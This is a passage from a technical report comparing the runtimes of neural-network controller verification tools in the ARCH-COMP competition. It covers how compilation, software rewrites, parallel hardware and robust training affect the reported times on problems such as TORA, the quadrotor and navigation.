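| JuliaReach | 19.5 s | 0.46 s | 0.15 s |

In 2023 JuliaReach appeared to be about 38 times slower than POLAR-Express. Its competition times are shorter than POLAR-Express's time, although they come from a different computer. The 2023 figure is fairer for an engineer who checks one controller once and has to wait for compilation, while the competition times are fairer for a program that runs thousands of analyses, where compilation hardly matters.

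Software changes can also alter the times even when the method stays the same. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 to 14 minutes on the same hardware after its developers rewrote the Taylor model libraries. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) describes speed-ups of up to ten times over the previous year for NNV and JuliaReach on some TORA problems.

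A tool's running times can vary from year to year even without a major rewrite of the tool. From 2025 to 2026, CORA's time for attitude control rose from 3.4 to 5.2 s, and immrax's times roughly doubled on most problems, though Sasaki and colleagues call the times of CORA, CROWN-Reach and immrax broadly comparable between the two years. Differences of up to about a factor of two between tools are therefore weak evidence that one method is faster.

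Parallel computing also makes the times harder to compare. The competition server has 64 processor cores, and CROWN-Reach analyses the pieces of the quadrotor's initial set in parallel. The difference in total computation between CROWN-Reach and CORA may therefore be even larger than their times of 3,466 s and 33 s suggest. JuliaReach analysed its 240 pieces for TORA one after another in 66 s, or about 0.3 s each, and could have finished much sooner in parallel. The published server specification lists no graphics processor, although CROWN-Reach and immrax can both use one. The tools are also written in different programming languages, which affects their speed.

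Changing only one part of a tool isolates that part's effect. Xie and Alanwar compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials this way. As a control, they made 280 paired runs on two oscillators with polynomial equations, and the two versions agreed exactly. Any difference on other systems therefore comes from the choice of polynomial. Comparisons between whole tools can't separate causes, because the network analysis, plant solver, settings and programming language all change at once.

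### The effect of the controller

The navigation problem has two controllers that differ only in how they were trained; the plant and specification are the same. A robot has to pass an obstacle and reach a goal after 6 s. Both controllers are networks with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The standard one was trained on single states, and the robust one on sets of states.

CORA took 412 s on the standard network and 2.3 s on the robust one, about 180 times less. CROWN-Reach was six times faster on the robust network than on the standard one. JuliaReach verified only the robust network, as did NNV in 2025. On the standard network, CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA, so here the training method matters far more than the choice between these two tools.

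A likely reason is that training on sets tends to make the network less sensitive to small changes in the state. Its output then varies less over each computed set, so less error carries into the next period. The competition includes only one such pair of networks, so the size of the effect may differ on other problems.

Robust training also does not guarantee a safe controller. In the double pendulum problem, the network labelled "more robust" has to keep all four variables within ±1.5 for 0.4 s, a narrower range than the one set for the less robust network. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each found a violation within 6 s of computation.
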